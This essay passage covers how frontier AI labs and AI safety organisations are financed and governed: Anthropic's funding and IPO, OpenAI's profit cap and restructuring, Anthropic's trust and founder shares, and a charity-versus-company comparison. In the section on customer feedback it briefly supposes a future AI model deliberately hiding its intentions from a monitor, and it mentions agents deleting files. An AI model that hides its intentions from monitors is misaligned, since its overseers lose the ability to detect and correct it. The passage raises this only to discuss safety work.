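| Date | Amount | Led by | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | not announced |
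| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | not announced |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC and Coatue | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Stock market listing | $1.5 trillion |

*Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gives the May 2026 valuation, and *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC* (Rhodes) lists that round's lead investors. By then, investors were buying into a business with revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026).

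Google and Amazon became Anthropic's largest shareholders among outside companies, and they are also its largest business partners by revenue, according to PitchBook (2026). Some of their funding depends on Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the contracts that Anthropic published in October. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though the target figures are secret, and Amazon's funding depends on milestones. By contrast, Open Philanthropy planned in 2017 to decide whether to renew its grant to OpenAI based on whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing the risks of AI.

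Anthropic does not receive all of its financing as cash. The chip-maker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its equipment. The normal interest rate is 9% a year, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion, the first year's interest would be about $3.9 billion, roughly twice what the thirteen donors in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

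Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at $81.3 billion. The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so it received roughly $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold the rest for about $2 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

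Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the same document that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Even the largest share sale in history covers only about a tenth of that commitment.

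### Did safety research need this much money?

The usual argument for commercial capital is that some dangers appear only in the largest models, so safety researchers have to work on those models. The surest way to get full access to one is to build it. Donors can't afford that, so a safety organisation that builds such models needs investors.

How far donors fell short depends on the period.

| Period | A cost at the frontier | What donors gave to AI safety |
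|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | $51 million: spending by OpenAI's nonprofit in 2018 | about $9 million in 2017 |
| 2019–2020 | about $5 million: outside estimates for training GPT-3 once | about $40 million in 2019 |
| 2022 | over $100 million: Altman's figure for training GPT-4 | about $85 million from the three main funds |
| 2026 | about $800 billion: Anthropic's future computing commitments | about $1.85 billion expected |

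The table includes different kinds of costs. A single training run is a small part of a lab's budget, because the lab also pays for staff and for experiments before the final run. Anthropic's computing commitments cover more than one year, and much of that computing will serve paying customers.

Even so, the table shows that the argument was weaker at first. In 2019, donors could have paid for GPT-3's training run several times over, though not for the rest of the lab. They also had much more money than they gave away. Moskovitz's fortune alone ran to billions of dollars, and a few rich donors could probably have kept a frontier lab going into the early 2020s if they had given up most of their other causes. By 2026, a frontier lab cost far more than they could afford.

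A harder problem for the argument is that OpenAI's $10 billion was an estimate of the cost of building AGI, and nobody had calculated the cost of learning how to make it safe. The rising price of computing explains why an organisation that wanted to build the most capable models had to find investors, but it doesn't show that safety research had to happen inside one.

Plenty of safety research didn't need investment on this scale. FAR.AI and, until 2026, Apollo Research did theirs as nonprofits. Anthropic's early results in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, came partly from small language models, which cost less to work with. If $10 million supports about 17 researchers for three years, the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022 could have supported 58 such teams for the same period, although the field almost certainly didn't have enough good researchers to fill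 them at the time.

When Anthropic announced its Series B, it cited its own research on sudden changes in the performance of large language models as evidence that safety needs to be studied at scale. A team that works only with small models could miss a problem that appears in larger ones. In 2021 outsiders also had few large models to study, and what they could do with those depended on the companies that owned them.

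Access to models has improved since then. Anyone can pay to use the labs' best models, and several companies publish the full weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of very capable ones. Researchers no longer have to build a model to test how it behaves or look inside it. They do still need to build models for research on training itself, such as how a particular stage of training changes a large model's goals. Some safety research therefore still needs a frontier lab, but probably a smaller share than in 2021.

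A better case for commercial capital rests on influence, which was already Open Philanthropy's main reason for funding OpenAI in 2017. Its reasoning was that if powerful AI comes soon, the organisations that build it will shape what happens, and it helps if some of them care about the risks. A lab has to stay near the frontier to have this influence, and donors can't pay for that. But the influence is only worth having if the lab behaves better than the company that would otherwise have taken its place and doesn't speed up the race too much.

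It also leaves the lab with little control over how much money it needs, because that depends on what rivals spend. In 2017 Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, citing the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. Anthropic's commitments are now about 80 times Sutskever's figure, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

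## Can a company's legal structure protect its safety mission from investors?

Investors can vote out a company's directors, sue them for neglecting profit, claim a share of what the company earns, or refuse to put in more money. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual rules about votes, lawsuits and profits to keep investors from pushing safety aside. But no charter can force investors to provide more money, and both companies have repeatedly needed it.

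### OpenAI's capped profit

From 2019, OpenAI's charity used a chain of intermediate entities to control the company it had set up for investors. Investors and employees held capped claims on the company's profits. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the charity.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore get back at most $1 billion. If the stake turned out to be worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive $2 billion. If it was worth $900 million, the investor would keep everything. In general:

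*investor's payment = the smaller of (value of the stake) and (cap × money invested)*

*charity's payment = value of the stake − investor's payment*

Until returns reached the cap, an investor in OpenAI had the same incentives as any other shareholder. Venture funds usually hope for a tenfold return, so a cap of 100 times leaves those incentives mostly unchanged. Later investors had lower caps, but OpenAI never published them all, and accounts of Microsoft's differ. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, put it at 100 times in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites a press rumour of 20 times. Microsoft's maximum return on its first $1 billion would be $100 billion under the first figure and $20 billion under the second.

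A cap does change investors' incentives when returns are close to it. Suppose the company can choose between a cautious plan that makes the $10 million stake worth $1 billion and a gamble with equal chances of $3 billion and nothing. An uncapped investor would prefer the gamble, which has an expected value of $1.5 billion. An investor capped at $1 billion would prefer the cautious plan, because the gamble's expected value to them is only $500 million. This is good for safety if the gamble is a hasty release of a dangerous model. But Weiss points out that capped investors also have less reason to give up money now for a larger gain later, and stricter safety standards may be that kind of investment.

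The rules on control looked stronger. Most of the charity's directors held no equity in OpenAI, and all of them had a legal duty to its mission. In its operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence that excluded artificial general intelligence, so the charity's board could one day deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

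### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

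The employees held claims on the company's profits, and OpenAI was arranging a sale that would let them cash in some of their equity at a valuation of about $86 billion. Chan Loui isn't surprised that they wanted Altman back. She points out that the charity's original staff had all moved to the company, so few people were left to stand up for the charity. Many employees may also have wanted Altman back because they admired him or resented a decision that nobody had properly explained to them.

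Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and most of its capital. Within three days of Altman's firing, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, but doing so might have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

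An independent review concluded that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode was not a direct test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The directors also explained themselves badly, and a better explanation might have kept some of the staff on their side.

However, a decision made for safety reasons could be even harder to defend. A board that blocked a profitable release would impose a definite loss to prevent a harm it could only predict. It would face employees with the same equity and a main supplier with the same interest in the product. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive seems to give it little control when the staff and the main supplier can leave with him.

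### How OpenAI lost the cap and kept the charity

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, reportedly on condition that it change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years. It then proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the charity would own a large stake but give up control.

The charity had little bargaining power. Its directors were part-time volunteers, and its most recent accounts showed about $19 million in assets, while investors valued the company at $157 billion. The compensation under discussion was $37.5 billion in equity. Wiblin argued that perhaps no sum was enough, because directing a leading AI developer could do more for the charity's mission than any amount of grantmaking. Chan Loui agreed that money could not really replace control, but she doubted that the board could still enforce the mission against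 so many outside investors, and thought a large endowment might be the best it could get.

The legal status of OpenAI's charity gave outsiders a way to intervene in the company's restructuring. The charity was incorporated in Delaware and registered in California, and the attorneys general of both states had authority to protect its assets. In April 2025 *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from a group of AI researchers and legal and financial experts, including three Nobel laureates, asked them to block the restructuring. The following month OpenAI revised its proposal so that the charity would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, after both attorneys general indicated they would not object to the final terms.

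| | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares, apparently with no cap |
| The charity's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares |
| Control of the company | The charity's board, through intermediate entities | The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director |
| Company's legal form | Limited liability company | Public benefit corporation |

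California's attorney general also obtained a written commitment on safety. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

Whether a 26% stake was fair compensation for removing the cap depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. The caps' total value isn't public, but suppose they added up to $300 billion and the charity had no other claim. Under the old rules, the charity would get nothing from the first $300 billion paid out and everything after that, whereas under the new rules it gets 26% of the total. The two amounts are equal when total payments reach about $405 billion ($300 billion ÷ 0.74). If payments reached $1 trillion, the charity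 would get $260 billion under the new rules, compared with $700 billion under the old ones.

On these assumptions, the charity gains from the exchange if OpenAI is moderately successful and loses heavily if it is spectacularly successful. The cap was meant for the second case, in which one company captures an enormous share of the value of AI. Investors therefore got the change that mattered most to them financially by attaching a condition to money that OpenAI needed.

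OpenAI's charitable foundation kept control of the company, though it is hard to tell how independent that control is. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the value of OpenAI's shares. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

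Management still makes the day-to-day decisions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks of each model, and then Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether it is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee has to step in if it disagrees.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's largest early donors, sued to stop the change. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026, about seven months after the restructuring, so the new structure stands. The verdict doesn't settle whether the restructuring was good for OpenAI's mission. Musk's roughly $38 million in gifts did not give him a say in what became of the charity, while two state officials influenced the terms before the deal closed.

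### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no charity above it. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This gives them wide discretion, since a director can justify delaying a risky model as responsible development or releasing it as good for shareholders and the people it would help. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

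Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) may matter most when somebody wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern.

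In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, which exists to serve a cause rather than particular people. It holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

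In October 2026 the trust's chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. None of the four made a career in AI research, which supports this view.

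The trust's power is indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's October filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and they receive advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time.

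The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not filled the seat by early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had split.

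For one designated seat of the trust's four, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and refer the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require such committees to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust can therefore fill three of the seven board seats alone, but it needs the agreement of either the committee or the staff to fill the fourth.

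### The founders' share

Anthropic gave its seven co-founders extra votes just before it went public, and it now has five kinds of share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the change was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
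|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A holding company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

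If every Class A share voted one way and the founders' Class F share voted the other, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. This gives them control over the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Neither selling more shares to the public nor giving shares away dilutes their majority. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give up 98% and keep their voting majority.

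The founders can direct the Class F share's votes only if most of them agree on how to use it. Otherwise its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, which in effect leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. Unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date, the Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once.

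Shareholders may still be able to change the trust. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Shortly before the October filing, loops searched the company's charter and found no such provision. The charter does allow the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agrees. The failsafe was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

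If the failsafe's threshold is a percentage of general votes, no supermajority is possible without the founders, because everyone else has only 49.9%. That would protect the trust from outside investors, but any successful attempt to abolish it would need the support of the executives it is supposed to oversee. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

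### Weiss's objections

Weiss calls designs of this kind "Aligned Structuring" and judges them by two tests. They must lead a company to make better decisions about safety and ethics than it otherwise would, and they must not drive away so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. He concludes that the idea is very fragile, though not inherently flawed, and that regulators shouldn't assume a company with such a structure serves the public better than one without it.

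He also argues that directors with no financial interest may be less tempted to ignore a danger, but may fail to notice it because they know less about the technology than the founders do. This concern applies to Anthropic's trust, although the trustees can make up for some of their inexperience by appointing directors who understand AI.

His more serious objection is that whoever supplies a start-up's capital, computing power or expertise has informal power over it, regardless of its charter. Even directors who care only about the public interest may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board faced much the same choice in November 2023.

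Profit caps have a related weakness, because the largest investors in AI companies often want more than a return on their shares. A technology company may invest to get early access to new models or to win a customer for its cloud business. The cap on Microsoft's returns did not limit what it could earn by selling computing power to OpenAI or by building OpenAI's models into its own products.

Weiss also thinks companies gain little from special legal forms. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Investors can agree in advance not to sue, and founders can write veto rights into an ordinary charter. He is probably right about everyday decisions. His argument is weaker when a buyer offers a very high price, as in Gadinis's Twitter example, because the directors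 then have to compare a definite sum with a public benefit that may never reach the shareholders.

The evidence on the financial costs is mixed. Investors normally use votes and board seats to monitor founders and prevent waste, so a start-up that gives those rights to outsiders instead may find it harder to raise capital. Weiss accepts that a few elite companies can do so anyway. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some investors to discount its shares, but its record share sale went ahead five months later.

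Founder control on its own is no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one share class have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The most promising companies are also the ones that can insist on founder control, so this doesn't prove that founder control improves performance.

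OpenAI's investors, by contrast, demanded a change and got the cap on their profits removed. Investors in the most sought-after AI companies seem more willing to give up votes than profits. A safety start-up shouldn't expect investors to be as tolerant, because it has less to offer them.

### Pressure that voting rules don't stop

The best argument for these structures is that they remove the most direct ways for investors to take over. Anthropic's public shareholders can't replace its board, and Amazon and Google have almost no votes despite their large stakes. A hostile bidder can't buy control on the stock market. The founders of an ordinary start-up usually have none of this protection after a few rounds of funding. OpenAI's charity also kept its control in 2025, although the company had first proposed ending it. That probably wouldn't have happened without a charity for the attorneys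 general to protect.

But much of the pressure on a frontier lab doesn't come through shareholders' votes. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for the computing it has promised to buy and to meet the conditions on some of Google's and Amazon's funding. Many of its employees own shares, and under the rule on the designated seat they could one day help decide who sits on the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees and its main supplier, Microsoft, forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman, although they had no formal power over it.

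Competition is even harder to guard against. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will relax their safeguards as they face more competition, including from Chinese models that will answer almost anything. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its research. A rule that protects the founders from shareholders doesn't help here, because the founders themselves would be deciding to keep up with rivals.

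Anthropic's structure therefore mainly protects its founders' judgement. It gives them more freedom to be careful than the heads of most listed companies have. If they become less careful, the trustees have to notice and then work through a board on which they can fill only three seats on their own. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also knew of no explicit requirement that Anthropic's board have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. OpenAI has a stronger rule on this point, since its safety committee can halt a release. But to do so, the committee may have to overrule a chief executive whom an earlier board tried and failed to remove.

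## Should a new safety organisation be a charity or a company?

Most AI safety organisations are charities, which is the simplest protection against investors because charities have none. Since 2024, several founders and funders have argued that too many new safety organisations are charities. AE Studio, a consulting business, made an early case for companies in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024). Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker, followed in April 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research in January 2026, and Carol N and Austin of Manifund in July 2026. Many of the best counterarguments come from commenters on these essays, especially Ben Stewart of Longview Philanthropy, who wrote in a personal capacity.

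Manifund and Stewart disagree less than their titles suggest. Manifund advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay, and to rely on donations only if nobody can. Stewart agrees that founders should consider starting a company, but he expects it to be the right choice much less often.

### Where the money would have gone

The most important argument for companies is probably Parikh's, that investors' money would otherwise do much less good than donors' money. He made it more precise in a reply to a commenter on *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, by supposing that founders could sell the good their organisation does. A dollar from a donor who shares their aims would then count as a cost, because it would have done good elsewhere, while a dollar from an ordinary investor would cost almost nothing. A charity therefore adds something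 only if it does more good than the donor's next-best grant would have done.

The size of the debt depends on the donor. Another commenter, Nick Laing, guessed that a dollar from other foundations might have five to ten times the counterfactual impact of a dollar from GiveWell, which already funds very effective health charities. By the same reasoning, an AI safety charity that persuaded a government to pay for its research could do almost as well on Parikh's accounting as a company. But most of the field's donations come from funders who would otherwise support similar work. The same is probably true of some of Apollo Research's investors, who the company says support its mission.

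A commenter called huw tried to quantify a similar choice in global health, between working for a charity and founding a company to donate the proceeds. In huw's model, a new charity from a well-known incubator raised about $6 million on average, while a start-up founder could donate about $56 million. The medians were much closer, at $500,000 and $2 million, because a few enormous successes raise the average for start-ups. The model also overestimates how much a new charity adds, since it doesn't subtract money that would have gone to other good charities. huw chose the charity anyway, partly because earlier work done just to earn money for donations had been demoralising.

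Investors also have far more money. BlueDot Impact estimates that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025, more than 300 times what the 13 main safety donors gave that year. This matters most for work that needs a lot of computing. Hobbhahn predicted in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that investors would usually provide money faster than donors.

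Stewart thinks the advantage may soon shrink. If donors have far more money than they can easily give away, a grant to a new charity takes less away from others. He finds it odd that Manifund expects a large increase in philanthropy yet concludes that founders should look for investors instead. He is right if the new money reaches charities quickly, but that depends on having people to distribute it.

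### Are there enough grantmakers?

Manifund doesn't believe that the number of trusted grantmakers can grow a hundredfold if funding does. In May 2026 Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), his colleague Julian Hazell also blames missed opportunities on a lack of staff.

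Several readers were sceptical. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also argued that if SFF can rely on temporary grantmakers who spend only a month or two on their decisions, Coefficient could do the same, and that if this approach doesn't work, SFF should stop using it. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want a wider range of funders, some uses of money fall below Coefficient's standard, and other requests are awaiting review. The new staff would also spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes longer than assessing applications.

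Marcus Abramovitch roughly estimated that the field had 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which he thought one person could easily handle. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the relevant number is how many more people could work in the field with funding. That is a better measure, but nobody in the exchange had an estimate of it. Abramovitch added that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to run projects.

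Funders could also check grants less thoroughly, as a commenter called Buhl suggested. Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction, and by September 2026 its typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives. But it still named staff time as the main limit on its work.

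Venture capital firms don't seem to be much more efficient than grantmakers. Stewart calculated that they invest $4 million to $8 million a year per employee, compared with $5.9 million at Coefficient. His figure for Coefficient is probably too low, because he divided $1 billion, roughly its AI budget, by its whole staff of about 170. An earlier version of Manifund's funder table lists 70 Coefficient staff working on AI safety, which comes to about $14 million each. A better argument for starting a company is that venture firms already employ tens of thousands of people, so a founder who raises money from them leaves grantmakers free to consider work that investors won't fund.

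Founders may also get an answer sooner from investors. Austin complained that donors play "funder chicken", in which each asks why the other isn't paying and weeks or months go by, while investors compete for a place in promising funding rounds. Carol N doubted that more philanthropic money would fix the delays, because grantmakers may hesitate mainly for fear of funding harmful or low-quality projects, in which case some of the delay is worthwhile.

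### What customers can and can't tell a founder

Charities usually hear from donors every 3 to 12 months, according to Manifund, whereas a company can learn within days whether customers want its product. Parikh adds that few people complain about a bad service if it is free. BlueDot argues that others can also learn from a company's bankruptcy, while research that nobody uses often fails unnoticed.

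Selling a tool may also make people more likely to use it. One commenter on Parikh's essay expected AI labs to adopt tools they had paid for, and to admire free ones without using them.

But customers pay to solve their own problems. Suppose an AI failure would cost a bank $1 million and cost everyone else $1 billion. The bank has a financial reason to spend up to $1 million to prevent it, although prevention is worth a thousand times more to the world. Customers' feedback is limited in the same way. A software firm can tell whether a monitoring tool stops its AI agents from deleting files, but not whether the tool would catch a future model that was deliberately hiding its intentions.

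Donors to AI safety usually want roughly what the founders want. A charity that tries to please them may adopt their mistaken ideas about how to make AI safer, but it is still trying to make AI safer. BlueDot argues that researchers who live on grants also have bad incentives, such as to chase prestigious publications and tell grantmakers what they like to hear. On balance, donors probably distort the work less than customers do, but they take longer to find out when it isn't working.

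Hobbhahn suggests looking for products where the customer's problem and the safety problem overlap. For example, a system that monitors AI agents for leaks of private data could later monitor them for signs of deception. His argument depends on future AI resembling today's, and he accepts that it shouldn't convince people who think safety requires theoretical breakthroughs.

He also lists ways a company could be "pulled sideways". Labs might ask a company that tests for dangerous behaviour to build capability tests and training environments (simulated tasks on which models learn), which pay better. Or the labs might be too small a market, and the company might turn to business customers whose problems have little to do with extreme risks. He worries about his own motivated reasoning, since almost any such change could bring in money for safety work later. One commenter recommended building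 whatever sells first, then returning to safety with more capital and a larger team. That could work, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from mission drift until the company returned to safety work.

Stewart's more general objection is that a few companies make most of the profits and a few projects probably do much of the good, but they are unlikely to be the same ones. Reaching the top in either profit or doing good usually takes an obsession, and a founder can't be obsessed with two separate goals. He doesn't much care whether a very profitable company exists if it does only a little good. If a company does a lot of good but makes little profit, he thinks a charity might have done as well.

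That last step does not follow, because a company that only covers its costs still saves donors money. But such a company would disappoint investors who need a tenfold return, so it would have to stay small or find unusually patient backers.

Pressure from investors can reduce the good a company does without changing its product. huw cites BetterHelp, an online therapy company that nearly doubled its prices in five years. huw argues that once user growth stalls, investors want the most profitable price, which is higher than the price that would help the most people. Parikh thinks people exaggerate such pressure, because companies rarely change direction much once they operate at scale. This doesn't really answer huw's example, because a company can raise its prices without changing direction.

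### Rewards for founders and staff

A company can offer its staff shares, which helps it compete with AI labs for engineers. Austin also thinks equity is a good way to decide who gets money, because founders whose companies succeed can fund their next project themselves. The founder of a successful charity has to persuade grantmakers again.

Stewart agrees that companies reward extreme success much better, but he considers executives' pay a poor guide to who deserves the credit. He also doubts that founders' fortunes will matter much if donors have money to spare. Large charities can still pay well. The chief executive of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year, and Coefficient now encourages some recipients to budget for higher salaries. But charities can't offer the chance of becoming extremely rich, which probably matters most for recruiting people who aren't already committed to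 the cause.

### Could a safety company make things worse?

A safety company can do harm even when its product works, because more reliable AI is also more useful, whereas a research charity that fails has usually just wasted money and time. One of Hobbhahn's readers asked whether businesses would use AI less if nobody built safety monitors. If so, selling monitors would raise the labs' income and perhaps speed up the development of more powerful systems. Hobbhahn conceded that good monitors could make commercial AI more capable, but thought they were unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work on capabilities full-time.

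AE Studio had made a similar argument in 2024, when it called the extra AI progress from safety start-ups negligible compared with existing investment in AI. It also cited its survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. But one start-up's contribution to safety is small too, so even a small contribution to AI progress can still outweigh it.

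People in the field disagree about which companies do harm. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, posted in 2025, a founder at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, described getting opposite verdicts on the same idea, sometimes from the same person a month apart. One commenter wrote that every company started by safety-conscious people seemed to have done more harm than good, but then limited the claim to companies that build general frontier models. Narrow AI companies offering useful services, the commenter said, were probably beneficial. Another thought almost all start-ups were good for the world, but that safety-minded founders were unusually tempted by the harmful kind because they expect very powerful AI before most people do, which gives them an advantage in betting on it.

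Being a charity doesn't remove this danger. OpenAI was a charity when Open Philanthropy funded it, and one of Muehlhauser's readers called that grant fairly terrible in hindsight. The danger depends more on what an organisation builds than on its legal form, but a company has a stronger incentive to build things that speed up AI, because customers will pay for them.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a charity receives a $5 million grant and spends all of it on its mission. A company with the same mission raises $20 million and spends 30% of it, or $6 million, on mission work. The other $14 million pays for sales, administration and features that customers want but that don't reduce serious risks. If a dollar of mission work does equal good in both organisations, the company does slightly more good than the charity. It would do the same amount if it spent 25% on the mission.

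That ignores where the money would have gone. If the donor's next-best grant would have done 80% as much good, the charity adds only $1 million worth of safety work. And if half the company's investors would otherwise have backed a similar safety company, only the other half of its money is new. Finally, the company's other spending may speed up AI. This harm can be measured by how much mission work it would take to undo it, after subtracting any harm the investors' money would have done elsewhere. The formulas are:

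*charity's contribution = grant × (1 − relative value of the donor's next-best grant)*

*company's contribution = new money × [mission share − (1 − mission share) × harm per other dollar]*

| Value of donor's next-best grant | Company's mission share | Investors' money that is new | Harm per other dollar | Charity adds | Company adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% | none | $5.0 million | $6.0 million |
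| 0% | 10% | 100% | none | $5.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | none | $1.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 80% | 10% | 100% | none | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 80% | 30% | 50% | none | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 20 cents | $1.0 million | $3.2 million |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 50 cents | $1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 20 cents | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |

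This comparison depends mostly on Parikh's argument. If the donor has a next-best grant that is 80% as good, a harmless company funded entirely with new money needs to spend only 5% on its mission to match the charity. But the company's lead depends on several favourable assumptions holding at once. In the last row, each assumption is somewhat less favourable, and the charity comes out ahead.

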